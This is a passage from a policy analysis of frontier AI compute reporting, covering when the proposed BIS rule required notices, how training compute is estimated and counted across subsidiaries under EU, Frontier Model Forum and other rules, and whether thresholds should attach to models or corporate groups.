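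The quarterly calendar works less well when a company decides on a run shortly before starting it. If the company already had the cluster and decided on 20 July to start training at once, it would finish on 6 September but not report the run until 15 October, 39 days later. Few companies plan such large runs at such short notice, but a run expected to stay well below the threshold might exceed it. The BIS design did not require companies to give notice of such runs between the quarterly dates.

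BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the rule. That is 1,000 hours each if there are five companies, or 333 hours each if there are 15. The lower figure is about 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. BIS also said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the thresholds, so there was a serious possibility that no company exceeded them.

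### What became of the rule

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He rescinded the executive order that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). BIS appears not to have issued a final rule since. An automatic tracker of the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal in February 2026, but such trackers may not show when an agency has abandoned a rule.

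The Trump administration has since approached reporting differently. The White House's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government selects models for this review using classified tests of their cyber capabilities rather than their training compute.

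### Before training, during training, at intervals or at release

The earliest due date in these designs is before training. The case for it starts from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" and to share information about this with the public or, if it was too sensitive, with governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what that information could be: the planned dates of training, the expected compute in FLOP, the clusters, the data, the security measures, the expected capabilities and the arrangements for testing.

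How much warning a government gets depends heavily on when the report is due. The table applies four possible rules to the imagined run, each with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A rule that requires notice within two weeks after a company learns it will cross the threshold follows the European model.

| When the first notice is due | Date in the example | Days before release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training: two weeks after the company completes its estimate | 15 June | 169 |
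| At fixed intervals: quarterly, with plans for six months | 15 July | 139 |
| During training: when the run passes 10^26 operations | 25 September | 67 |
| At release | 1 December | 0 |

Notice before training gives evaluators the most time to prepare. Belfield adds that security agencies could use the notice to protect the data and the cluster from spies, and that police, schools and job centres might also want to prepare. But the company can supply only forecasts before training, and it can be wrong about what the model will be able to do.

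A company can correct those forecasts in a notice during training. Belfield points out that capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so he wants companies to explain in advance how they will watch for them. A company could be required to report if its compute estimate rose by more than, for example, a quarter, or if the model passed a risk threshold early. But a report during training comes late if it is the only notice, and a developer can pass the threshold near the very end of a run.

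Fixed intervals suit information that has no natural start date, such as the capacity of a group's clusters. They also let companies assign staff to known filing dates, which BIS gave as one of its reasons for choosing a quarterly schedule. But fixed intervals delay reports of training runs, which now last weeks and can start and finish within a single quarter. BIS's six-month planning horizon helps only if the company has planned the run by the filing date.

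At release, the company can report actual compute and complete test results instead of estimates. This is the best time to collect figures for revising thresholds, but it is too late to arrange tests, and a model kept for internal use may never be released. The voluntary review of June 2026 provides access up to 30 days before release, but the Congressional Research Service warns that it leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

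The best arrangement is therefore a short notice before training and a correction when training ends. A regulator would learn of the run early and eventually have a reliable compute figure. Developers could then use quarterly filings to report clusters and changes, rather than to disclose new runs.

### When does training begin?

A company can give notice before training only if training has a recognisable beginning. Pre-training usually does, but later stages are harder to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The company can continue this for months, stop to inspect the results, resume from an earlier version, or split the work into branches and keep the best one.

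BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and it included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later stages therefore counted as training, but the definition did not specify whether they belonged to the same run as pre-training. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training in January, then 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning in April and again in July, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The executive order's interim threshold covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this model would have crossed it in July. BIS applied its threshold to a "training run", so the company could have argued that it had conducted three runs, each below the threshold.

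Repeated updating makes the problem worse. If a model starts at 9 × 10^25 operations and the company adds another 3 × 10^24 in an update every two weeks, the total passes 10^26 with the fourth update, which is otherwise no different from the third or the fifth. A company that treats each update as routine maintenance may have no meeting, budget request or launch date at which anyone would remember to notify the government.

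A rule can avoid the need for a start date by requiring a running total of the compute used for each model, including the versions it came from. The company would notify the government as soon as it expected the total to pass the threshold within six months. In the example with fortnightly updates, the notice would be due before the first update. After that, the company could report the new total every quarter, or sooner if it rose by half. This requires more bookkeeping than a single notice, but companies that update their models need to track versions anyway.

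### Totals for development and automated research

Even a perfect count for every model would leave out most of a large cluster's capacity. The imagined company's cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, and the reported run accounts for 13% of that. The company might use the rest for small experiments, abandoned runs, producing training data, serving customers, or running AI systems that do research for it.

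Some writers want companies to report more than training compute, because a government that saw only final training runs would underestimate a developer that uses a lot of compute on experiments and then trains an efficient final model.

Automated research is a more specific reason to report how compute is used. A company could move half its cluster from training models to running AI systems that write code, design experiments and test new algorithms, without starting a reportable training run. If the research succeeded, the next model could be more capable with the same training compute, and the reporting threshold would give no warning of the change. A rising share of compute for automated research would be an earlier sign, though not proof, because a research system can use a lot of compute and still produce little.

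Some uses of compute fall into more than one category. When an AI agent trains a small model to test an idea, the work is both an experiment and an internal use of AI. I would be wary of asking for precise figures, which could take weeks of accounting without making the categories any clearer. Rounded shares would be enough to show a trend if the definitions stay the same from year to year. No single event would trigger such a report, so it suits a fixed schedule, once or twice a year.

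### What a model report should contain

Belfield's list is a good starting point, but the items differ in value. For the purposes that compute reporting can serve, a notice before training needs:

- the names of the developer and its ultimate parent, and a contact who can answer questions;
- the planned start and end dates;
- the expected number of operations, to two significant figures, and the method of estimating it;
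- the location, owner and total speed of each cluster;
- the teams that will test the model, inside and outside the company, and how long they will have.

When training ends, the company would replace the forecasts with actual figures, explain any large difference, and add the date of first internal use. It would submit test results when they were ready.

Belfield's remaining items are more debatable. A short description of the training data is worth including if the data contain biological sequences, because these can make a model dangerous with much less total compute. The expected capability level is useful mainly as a check. Belfield suggests comparing it with the compute, duration and dataset size, and asking questions if they are inconsistent. The cluster's energy source would help estimate emissions, but it adds little to a report about frontier training.

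### Legal authority

BIS based its rule on a statute about defence production, and a critic could argue that asking for red-teaming results is really safety regulation. BIS's answer was that the armed forces and their suppliers will use these models, so the government has to know whether they are reliable. That is a convincing reason to ask about the number of developers and the capacity of their clusters, which are ordinary subjects for an industrial survey, but a less convincing reason to ask every possible question about safety. *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

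The Defense Production Act also needs regular renewal. The information power that BIS used is not among the few permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). By August 2026 the expiry date was 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and a House committee had voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the administration using the Act in October, which suggests that Congress has extended it but does not establish that the information power is still in force. A dedicated statute, such as the FRONTIER Act with a compute figure added, would remove this doubt, and a new president could not rescind it by order.

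### Burden

Business groups objected mainly to the frequency of reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the Commerce Department that it had not justified quarterly reporting, and asked for annual reports instead. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for reports once or twice a year in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, asked for fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers, and a registry of chips in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024).

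Reporting would cost little compared with training. If each of 15 companies spent 333 hours a year on it at an assumed $150 an hour, each would pay about $50,000. At the March 2026 rental price, the chips for the imagined run would cost about $326 million. BIS may have underestimated the work, but even ten times as many hours would cost only about 0.15% of that amount. Belfield also argues that companies already have the information, because they cannot plan a frontier run without it.

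Annual reports would save some work but be much less useful. If the imagined company reported its past year's activity each January, the government would first hear of the run 45 days after the model's release. Asking for plans a year ahead would not fully solve this, because in January 2025 the company had not finished its estimate. A better concession to the Chamber and CCIA would be to keep the early notice short and ask the long questions less often. Answering those questions takes most of the time, and answers about security or ownership may change little from one quarter to the next.

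### Trade secrets

Competitors can use a training schedule to predict when a new model will be released, and a compute total to estimate what it cost. Belfield accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting this information. He suggests giving governments the full details when publishing them would do disproportionate harm, and he notes that reporting to a government should not raise the competition-law concerns that arise when rivals exchange such details privately.

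The BIS proposal would have kept all responses confidential under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. This protects companies, but it also prevents researchers from checking the figures and the public from preparing for new models. A training run's planned start date is much less sensitive after the model's release, so a rule could keep forecasts secret and allow a rounded compute total to be published later. Some companies would still object, because even an old total helps competitors work out how efficiently a company trains its models.

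### Leaks

A government file on frontier developers could contain the locations of their clusters, their security measures and their models' most dangerous capabilities, and confidentiality rules would not prevent its theft. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, although its draft had companies send their first notices by email. The Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about the voluntary review of 2026, warning that concentrating model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

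Belfield replies that some of this information is already hard to hide. Satellite images show very large clusters and the gas turbines or power plants that supply them. He proposes that companies publish only a general assurance about their security and give the details to governments. That reduces the risk from publication, but someone could still steal the details from the government.

Collecting less information is the more effective protection. A regulator can track training runs with dates, compute totals and names, and anyone who stole those would learn commercial secrets but not how to break into a data centre. Detailed security plans and dangerous test results could stay at the company, where officials with security clearance would read them. The BIS questionnaire would have gathered all of this through one procedure, so separating the compute figures from the security details would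 make a leak less harmful without reducing what the government knows about compute.

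## How is compute counted when several companies share the work?

Suppose three subsidiaries of a corporate group share the work on one model. Subsidiary A pre-trains the model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, after abandoning an earlier branch of training that used 2 × 10^25. Subsidiary B adds reinforcement learning with 4 × 10^25. Subsidiary C uses 1 × 10^25 to produce synthetic data (training data that an AI model generates) for A's pre-training. Depending on which of these operations a rule counts, the model's training compute is 0.7, 1.1, 1.2 or 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The same model can therefore fall below or above a threshold of 10^26.

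Each subsidiary has to estimate its own compute before anyone can add up the figures. There are two ways to make the estimate, and different companies in the group may hold the information needed for each method.

### Estimating from the model's design

The researchers who design a model know how many parameters it has and how much data they train it on. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters to process every token, training compute is approximately

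C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Running the model on a token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If A's model has 500 billion parameters and A trains it on 23.3 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.33 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

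The formula leaves out some operations, such as those that grow with the length of the text the model reads at once. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

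Larger errors come from putting the wrong numbers into the formula. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. For these models, P should include only the active parameters. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and 200 billion are active, using the full number would overstate the compute tenfold. D also has to count repeated uses of the same token. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model is trained on 61 billion distinct tokens, 164 times each, so D is about 10 trillion.

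### Estimating from the chips

A data-centre company can estimate compute without knowing anything about the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak rate (H) and the share of that peak they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U.

If A used 50,000 H100 chips for 40.5 days, at the peak of 10^15 operations per second and the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the total is again about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, when the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. A group can similarly apply the formula to each subsidiary's chips and add the results.

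Utilisation is the hardest of these quantities to know. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so an estimate based only on the chips and the dates could be wrong by a factor of two or more. A developer can measure its own utilisation much more accurately, but it has to use the peak rate for the number format it used, because chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

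Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of the product) to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If one method gives 0.85 × 10^26 and the other 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^26, just above the American threshold. The annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which in this example would give 0.99 × 10^26, just below the threshold.

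The European Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 1.4 × 10^26 could therefore have used as little as 0.98 × 10^26. Of the four possible totals for the group's model, only 0.7 × 10^26 would stay on the same side of 10^26 with a 30% error in either direction.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

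The formula based on 6 × P × D works well for pre-training, but B would undercount its compute for reinforcement learning if it applied the formula only to the tokens its model learned from. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. If it generates ten attempts of equal length and learns from only one, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token used in training, and training takes another six. The total is about 26, more than four times what the formula gives.

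The imbalance can be far greater, as in Erben and colleagues' example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP because the system searched through possible continuations. Training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, roughly 500 times less.

B could use the chip-based method instead, but it would need a separate utilisation figure, because chips generally achieve less of their peak performance when generating text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests how uncertain this number is. If B's chips ran at 10% and B assumed 40%, it would report four times the compute it actually used.

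C generates text but does no training. If it uses a dense model with 500 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, it uses 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 10^25 FLOP. Even if C keeps only the best trillion tokens, the Commission would still count the whole 10^25, because C had to generate all the text to select the best of it.

### Which operations count

The narrowest approach is to count only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. They gave three reasons: research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data) used little compute, and developers would have to measure again every time they fine-tuned a model. The second reason is now weaker. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Erben and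 colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. In the group example, B's reinforcement learning uses more than half as much compute as A's pre-training.

Three published sets of rules cover more than pre-training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI developers, makes recommendations in its *Issue Brief*. The European Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the AI Act. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles designed mainly to prevent developers from avoiding regulation through creative accounting. The table compares how each would treat the main types of work.

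| Work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to improve capabilities | Counts, by implication | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning only to reduce risks to society | Not addressed | Counts | Exempt, if the developer can justify it |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Not addressed | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
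| Training a teacher model | Not addressed | Does not count | Counts |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Abandoned branches | Does not count | Does not count, by implication | Counts |
| Exploratory research | Not addressed | Does not count | Unclear |

A teacher model is one whose outputs a developer uses to train another model, a technique called distillation. Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek to show why it matters whether the teacher's training is counted. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, which it had used as a teacher for V3. Under the Commission's guidelines, a group could likewise leave the compute used to train a large internal teacher out of the total for a smaller model, though it would have to count the compute used to generate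 any private synthetic data with that teacher.

Whether to count repeated calculations is a more technical dispute. Developers often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then recalculate them when needed. If A repeated the whole forward pass, each token would take about eight operations per parameter instead of six, which would add 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to A's pre-training. The Frontier Model Forum excludes these operations because they don't make the model more capable, and the Commission's guidelines also let developers leave them out. Casper and colleagues prefer to count the operations the hardware actually performs.

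The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It does not explicitly mention abandoned branches, but this exclusion would normally cover A's failed branch. This creates a fine distinction for synthetic data. If C generates ten samples and keeps one, the compute for all ten counts, but if C generates an entire dataset as an experiment, finds it useless and discards it, none of that compute counts.

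### Four totals for one model

Counting only pre-training gives 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP for the group's model. The Frontier Model Forum's rules add B's reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The rules do not mention synthetic data, so this total assumes that C's work does not count. The Commission includes C's work because the data are private, and reaches 1.2 × 10^26. If C published the data, the Commission's total would fall to 1.1 × 10^26, even though the model and the work behind it would be the same. Casper and colleagues also include the abandoned branch, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^26.

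This model crosses the European threshold of 10^25 whichever rule is used, since even the lowest total is seven times as high. Whether it crosses 10^26 depends on the rule. Under the BIS proposal, B's work would probably have counted as training, but the group could have called it a separate run.

Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method is not critical, because the compute used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the difference between 0.7 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 is about six months of growth. This argument is convincing for developers at the frontier, whose next model will probably cross the threshold under any rule. It is less convincing for a developer that wants to stay just below the threshold, because it can move work from a category that counts to one that does not.

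### Why the rules differ

The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both use compute as a rough measure of what a model can do, so they try to exclude operations that do not affect the finished model. They differ on synthetic data partly because the Commission has to follow the AI Act. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. In a study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues recommended excluding reusable synthetic data, because other developers could train on the same data and an auditor might not be able to tell which model had produced it. They acknowledged that the recital suggested counting it.

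Casper and colleagues come closer to measuring the effort behind a model. They argue that if a developer trains several versions and picks the best, the rejected versions were part of the process that produced it. They also point out that the Frontier Model Forum represents the interests of technology companies, which have a reason to prefer a narrow count. Two of the three authors had funding from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the third worked there.

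Counting everything has its own problems. If A abandoned its first branch because of a software fault, that branch did nothing to improve the final model. Counting it would make a careless developer's model look more powerful than an identical one from a careful developer. The exemption for safety work is also hard to apply. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor could check, but Erben and colleagues advise against any exemption because safety training can make a model more capable.

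The Commission's approach seems the most sensible of the three for deciding whether one model crosses a threshold, apart from its treatment of teacher models. The exclusions make little sense for measuring how much compute a group has, because the group could use the chips that run failed experiments for something else. Casper and colleagues also propose that developers file itemised reports, which would avoid having to choose a single definition. If the group listed the 7, 2, 4 and 1 × 10^25 separately, a regulator could calculate all four totals.

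### Adding up without double counting

In the example, A has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, B 4 × 10^25 and C 1 × 10^25, so no subsidiary reaches 10^26 by itself, even if every operation counts. The compute used on a model therefore has to be added up as the model passes from one company to the next. The European Commission treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include separate legal entities in a formal partnership.

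When several companies contribute to a total, they may report the same operations twice. If a separate data-centre subsidiary owns the chips A uses, both companies can truthfully say they used 48.6 million chip-hours on the pre-training run, but the group should count those hours only once.

Compute can be counted twice when two models share a base model. Suppose the group also makes a coding model by fine-tuning A's pre-trained model with another 1 × 10^25 FLOP. By the Commission's count, the original product took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the coding model 0.9 × 10^26. Both figures correctly include the 8 × 10^25 FLOP that A and C used, because both models depend on it. Adding the figures gives 2.1 × 10^26, but the companies performed only 1.3 × 10^26 operations on these models. A group can avoid this double counting by giving the base model its own entry and listing the models that use it.

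The Frontier Model Forum would reduce such overlapping reports. When several variants of one base model cross a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. This would save work, but a regulator that received only those reports could not work out the group's total compute.

Compute counts can differ much more when separately trained models are combined. Suppose ten companies each train a model with 10^25 FLOP and then merge them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would count the compute behind all the combined parameters, which is at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, at 10^25 FLOP, because merging models does not add their capabilities together. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and say regulators might need to change it if that happened.

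### Joint ventures and rented chips

In a joint venture, the total for the model should include every partner's contribution, however they divide ownership. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be in some cases. Which company should file the total is a separate question.

A joint venture's compute is hard to assign to a corporate group. If two partners each own half and neither controls the venture, a rule that counts only the compute of companies a group controls could leave the venture out of both groups' totals. Including all of its compute in both totals would count it twice. A rule could divide the compute by how much each partner used or paid for, as long as the total for the model itself was not divided.

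Counting compute by who owns the chips would be badly misleading when developers rent them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, the Chinese developer MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research and development. A count based on ownership would put both companies' totals close to zero and attribute their work to the chips' owners. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and training that Anthropic does there should count towards Anthropic's total.

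The cloud company's bill shows the type of chip and the number of hours, and the customer can supply the utilisation. A developer that buys outputs from another company's model usually doesn't know how large the model is, so Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates, based partly on the market price of compute. The uncertainty may not matter much. If a developer bought 2 trillion tokens from a model with 200 billion active parameters, generating them would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the American threshold. If the true figure were five times higher, it would still be only 4% of the threshold.

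### When another company modifies the model

Suppose B is an independent company that obtains A's model and continues training it for its own purposes. The Commission generally considers B the provider of a new, modified model if B uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. The original took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, including the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the threshold is about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. B's reinforcement learning used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so B becomes a provider. Because the original exceeded 10^25 FLOP and A did not successfully contest its classification as a model with systemic risk, the modified model is also classified that way, and B must notify the Commission.

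The limit is relative because modifying a large model takes more compute than making a similar change to a small one. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would reach it, but expected the number to grow. The one-third figure is a guide to the underlying question, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

If the modifying company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is an eighth of the limit B would face if it knew A's total, so B would have good reason to ask A for the figure.

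It is less clear how much compute B would have to report. Under the guidelines, a notice should give the amount of compute that triggered the duty to notify, which B could take to mean the 4 × 10^25 it used itself. A would separately have reported 8 × 10^25. The Commission could add the two, but neither notice would have to state that the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26. If B were working on A's behalf, A would have to include B's compute in its own total. In a corporate group, where the parent can direct both companies, the Commission would have a strong argument that B was working on A's behalf, though it decides such questions case by case. Control of the model's parameters may be an important factor.

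Successive modifications could also cause difficulty. Suppose company X adds 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to A's model and passes it to company Y, which adds 3 × 10^25. X has added 31%, which is below the limit. Y's addition is 29% of the compute used for the model it received, but 38% of what A originally used. The guidelines do not explain which comparison applies. If Y's addition is compared with the model it received, total compute can grow from 8 × 10^25 to 13.5 × 10^25 FLOP without X or Y becoming a provider.

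Casper and colleagues propose that a developer building on a model that anyone can download should count only the compute it adds, because the original model is already available to everyone and its compute may be impossible to trace. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a group could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave the first half of the training out of its count.

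### How much compute goes to final training runs

Even a report that tracked a model across every company that worked on it would leave out most of a developer's spending on research and development compute. The best public evidence comes from Denain and Wu, who compared the cost of the final training runs of released models with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. They used Epoch AI's earlier estimates for OpenAI, and documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

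| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research. By these estimates, a report covering only final training runs would miss about 77% to 90% of spending on research and development compute. The gap would be somewhat smaller under the European Commission's rules, which also count compute used to generate private synthetic data. The figures exclude the cost of serving customers.

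The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the operations in each final run and converted them into dollars using assumed ranges for utilisation and rental prices. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces the company's share to 12.2% (plausible range 6.4% to 23.5%), but that figure is probably too low because the total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's total covers only payments to outside compute suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

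A share of spending also differs from a share of operations. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently, because researchers wait between runs and jobs fail. If final runs took 10% of the chip-hours at 40% utilisation and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations, and a per-model report would still leave out the rest.

Three companies are a small sample, and the most recent data are from September 2025. But final runs were a minority of spending at all three, even though the companies differ greatly in size. A model's training compute can also fall while its developer's resources grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although the infrastructure available for AI continued to grow.

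## Should the threshold attach to a model or to a corporate group?

A developer can grow while its models' training compute shrinks, as seems to have happened at OpenAI between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A regulator that watched only individual models would miss that growth. A threshold for the whole group would reveal it, but might also cover large companies that do little with AI.

### Four designs

The simplest design sets a fixed threshold for the compute used to train a single model, as the EU does at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26. It covers a developer of any size that trains a model above the threshold. To tell whether it is covered, a developer needs only its own compute figure, which it can estimate before training. As budgets grow and chips improve, more models cross the threshold each year.

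A relative threshold moves with the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a version in which the regulator finds the largest existing model every three months and covers new models trained with at least a tenth as much compute. This keeps the number of covered models fairly steady. But a developer can't tell from its own records whether it has to comply, because that depends on how much compute a competitor used. The regulator therefore needs compute reports, or good estimates, before it can set the threshold.

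One exceptional run could also raise the threshold for every other developer. The largest estimate on a public list kept by Epoch AI is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If another company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with as much compute as Grok-3 would fall below it without being any less capable.

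A group threshold covers a company and its affiliates together, and is usually set by their revenue or their spending on AI. Revenue already appears in a company's accounts, but AI spending is harder to measure because a group has to separate it from its other spending. Over time, inflation and rising AI budgets bring more groups above a fixed sum, while cheaper compute lets the groups below it train larger models.

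A combined design uses two or more of these tests. The law covers fewer companies than any one test would if a developer has to meet all of them, and more if meeting one is enough. The developer has to keep records for each test, and the thresholds go out of date at different rates.

### How many models will cross a fixed threshold?

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above several thresholds up to 2028. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in data from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training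 compute. The largest model's own share has varied a lot, so they let it range from 5% to 50% and ran the forecast 1,000 times.

The table gives the median of those runs, with the 90% range in brackets. The columns for fixed thresholds are running totals, while the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
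|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

On the median figures, about 48 new models would cross 10^25 FLOP in 2028, compared with 15 under the relative threshold. The median count under the relative threshold is steady, but a regulator planning for 2028 would still have to allow for anywhere from seven to 35 models.

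Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers by a different method, starting from investment in the largest training run. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent. The database leaves out many models well below the frontier, so the forecasts probably undercount the models above a threshold once that threshold is far below the compute used in the largest runs.

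Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. The test offers limited support because they had used data from the same years to build the forecast. Their assumption about how much compute goes to training released models is also uncertain. They note an estimate of 90% for 2024 from another model, while Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest that final training runs take a small part even of research budgets. If developers keep moving compute from final runs to experiments and to running their models, fewer models will cross the thresholds than either forecast suggests.

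Actual counts are hard to establish. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that probably used less but might not have. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the count fits the forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of that year but cannot be used to check the forecast for 2026. Only two models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

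Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Regulators who rely on public estimates would often be unable to tell whether a model is above a threshold.

The 33 models come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If each group files one regular report covering all its models, the regulator's work grows with the number of groups, which is likely to rise more slowly than the number of models.

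### The case for covering companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Many people had expected OpenAI's next model to be far larger than GPT-4. Instead, OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it beat other frontier models in mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects, and it almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it.

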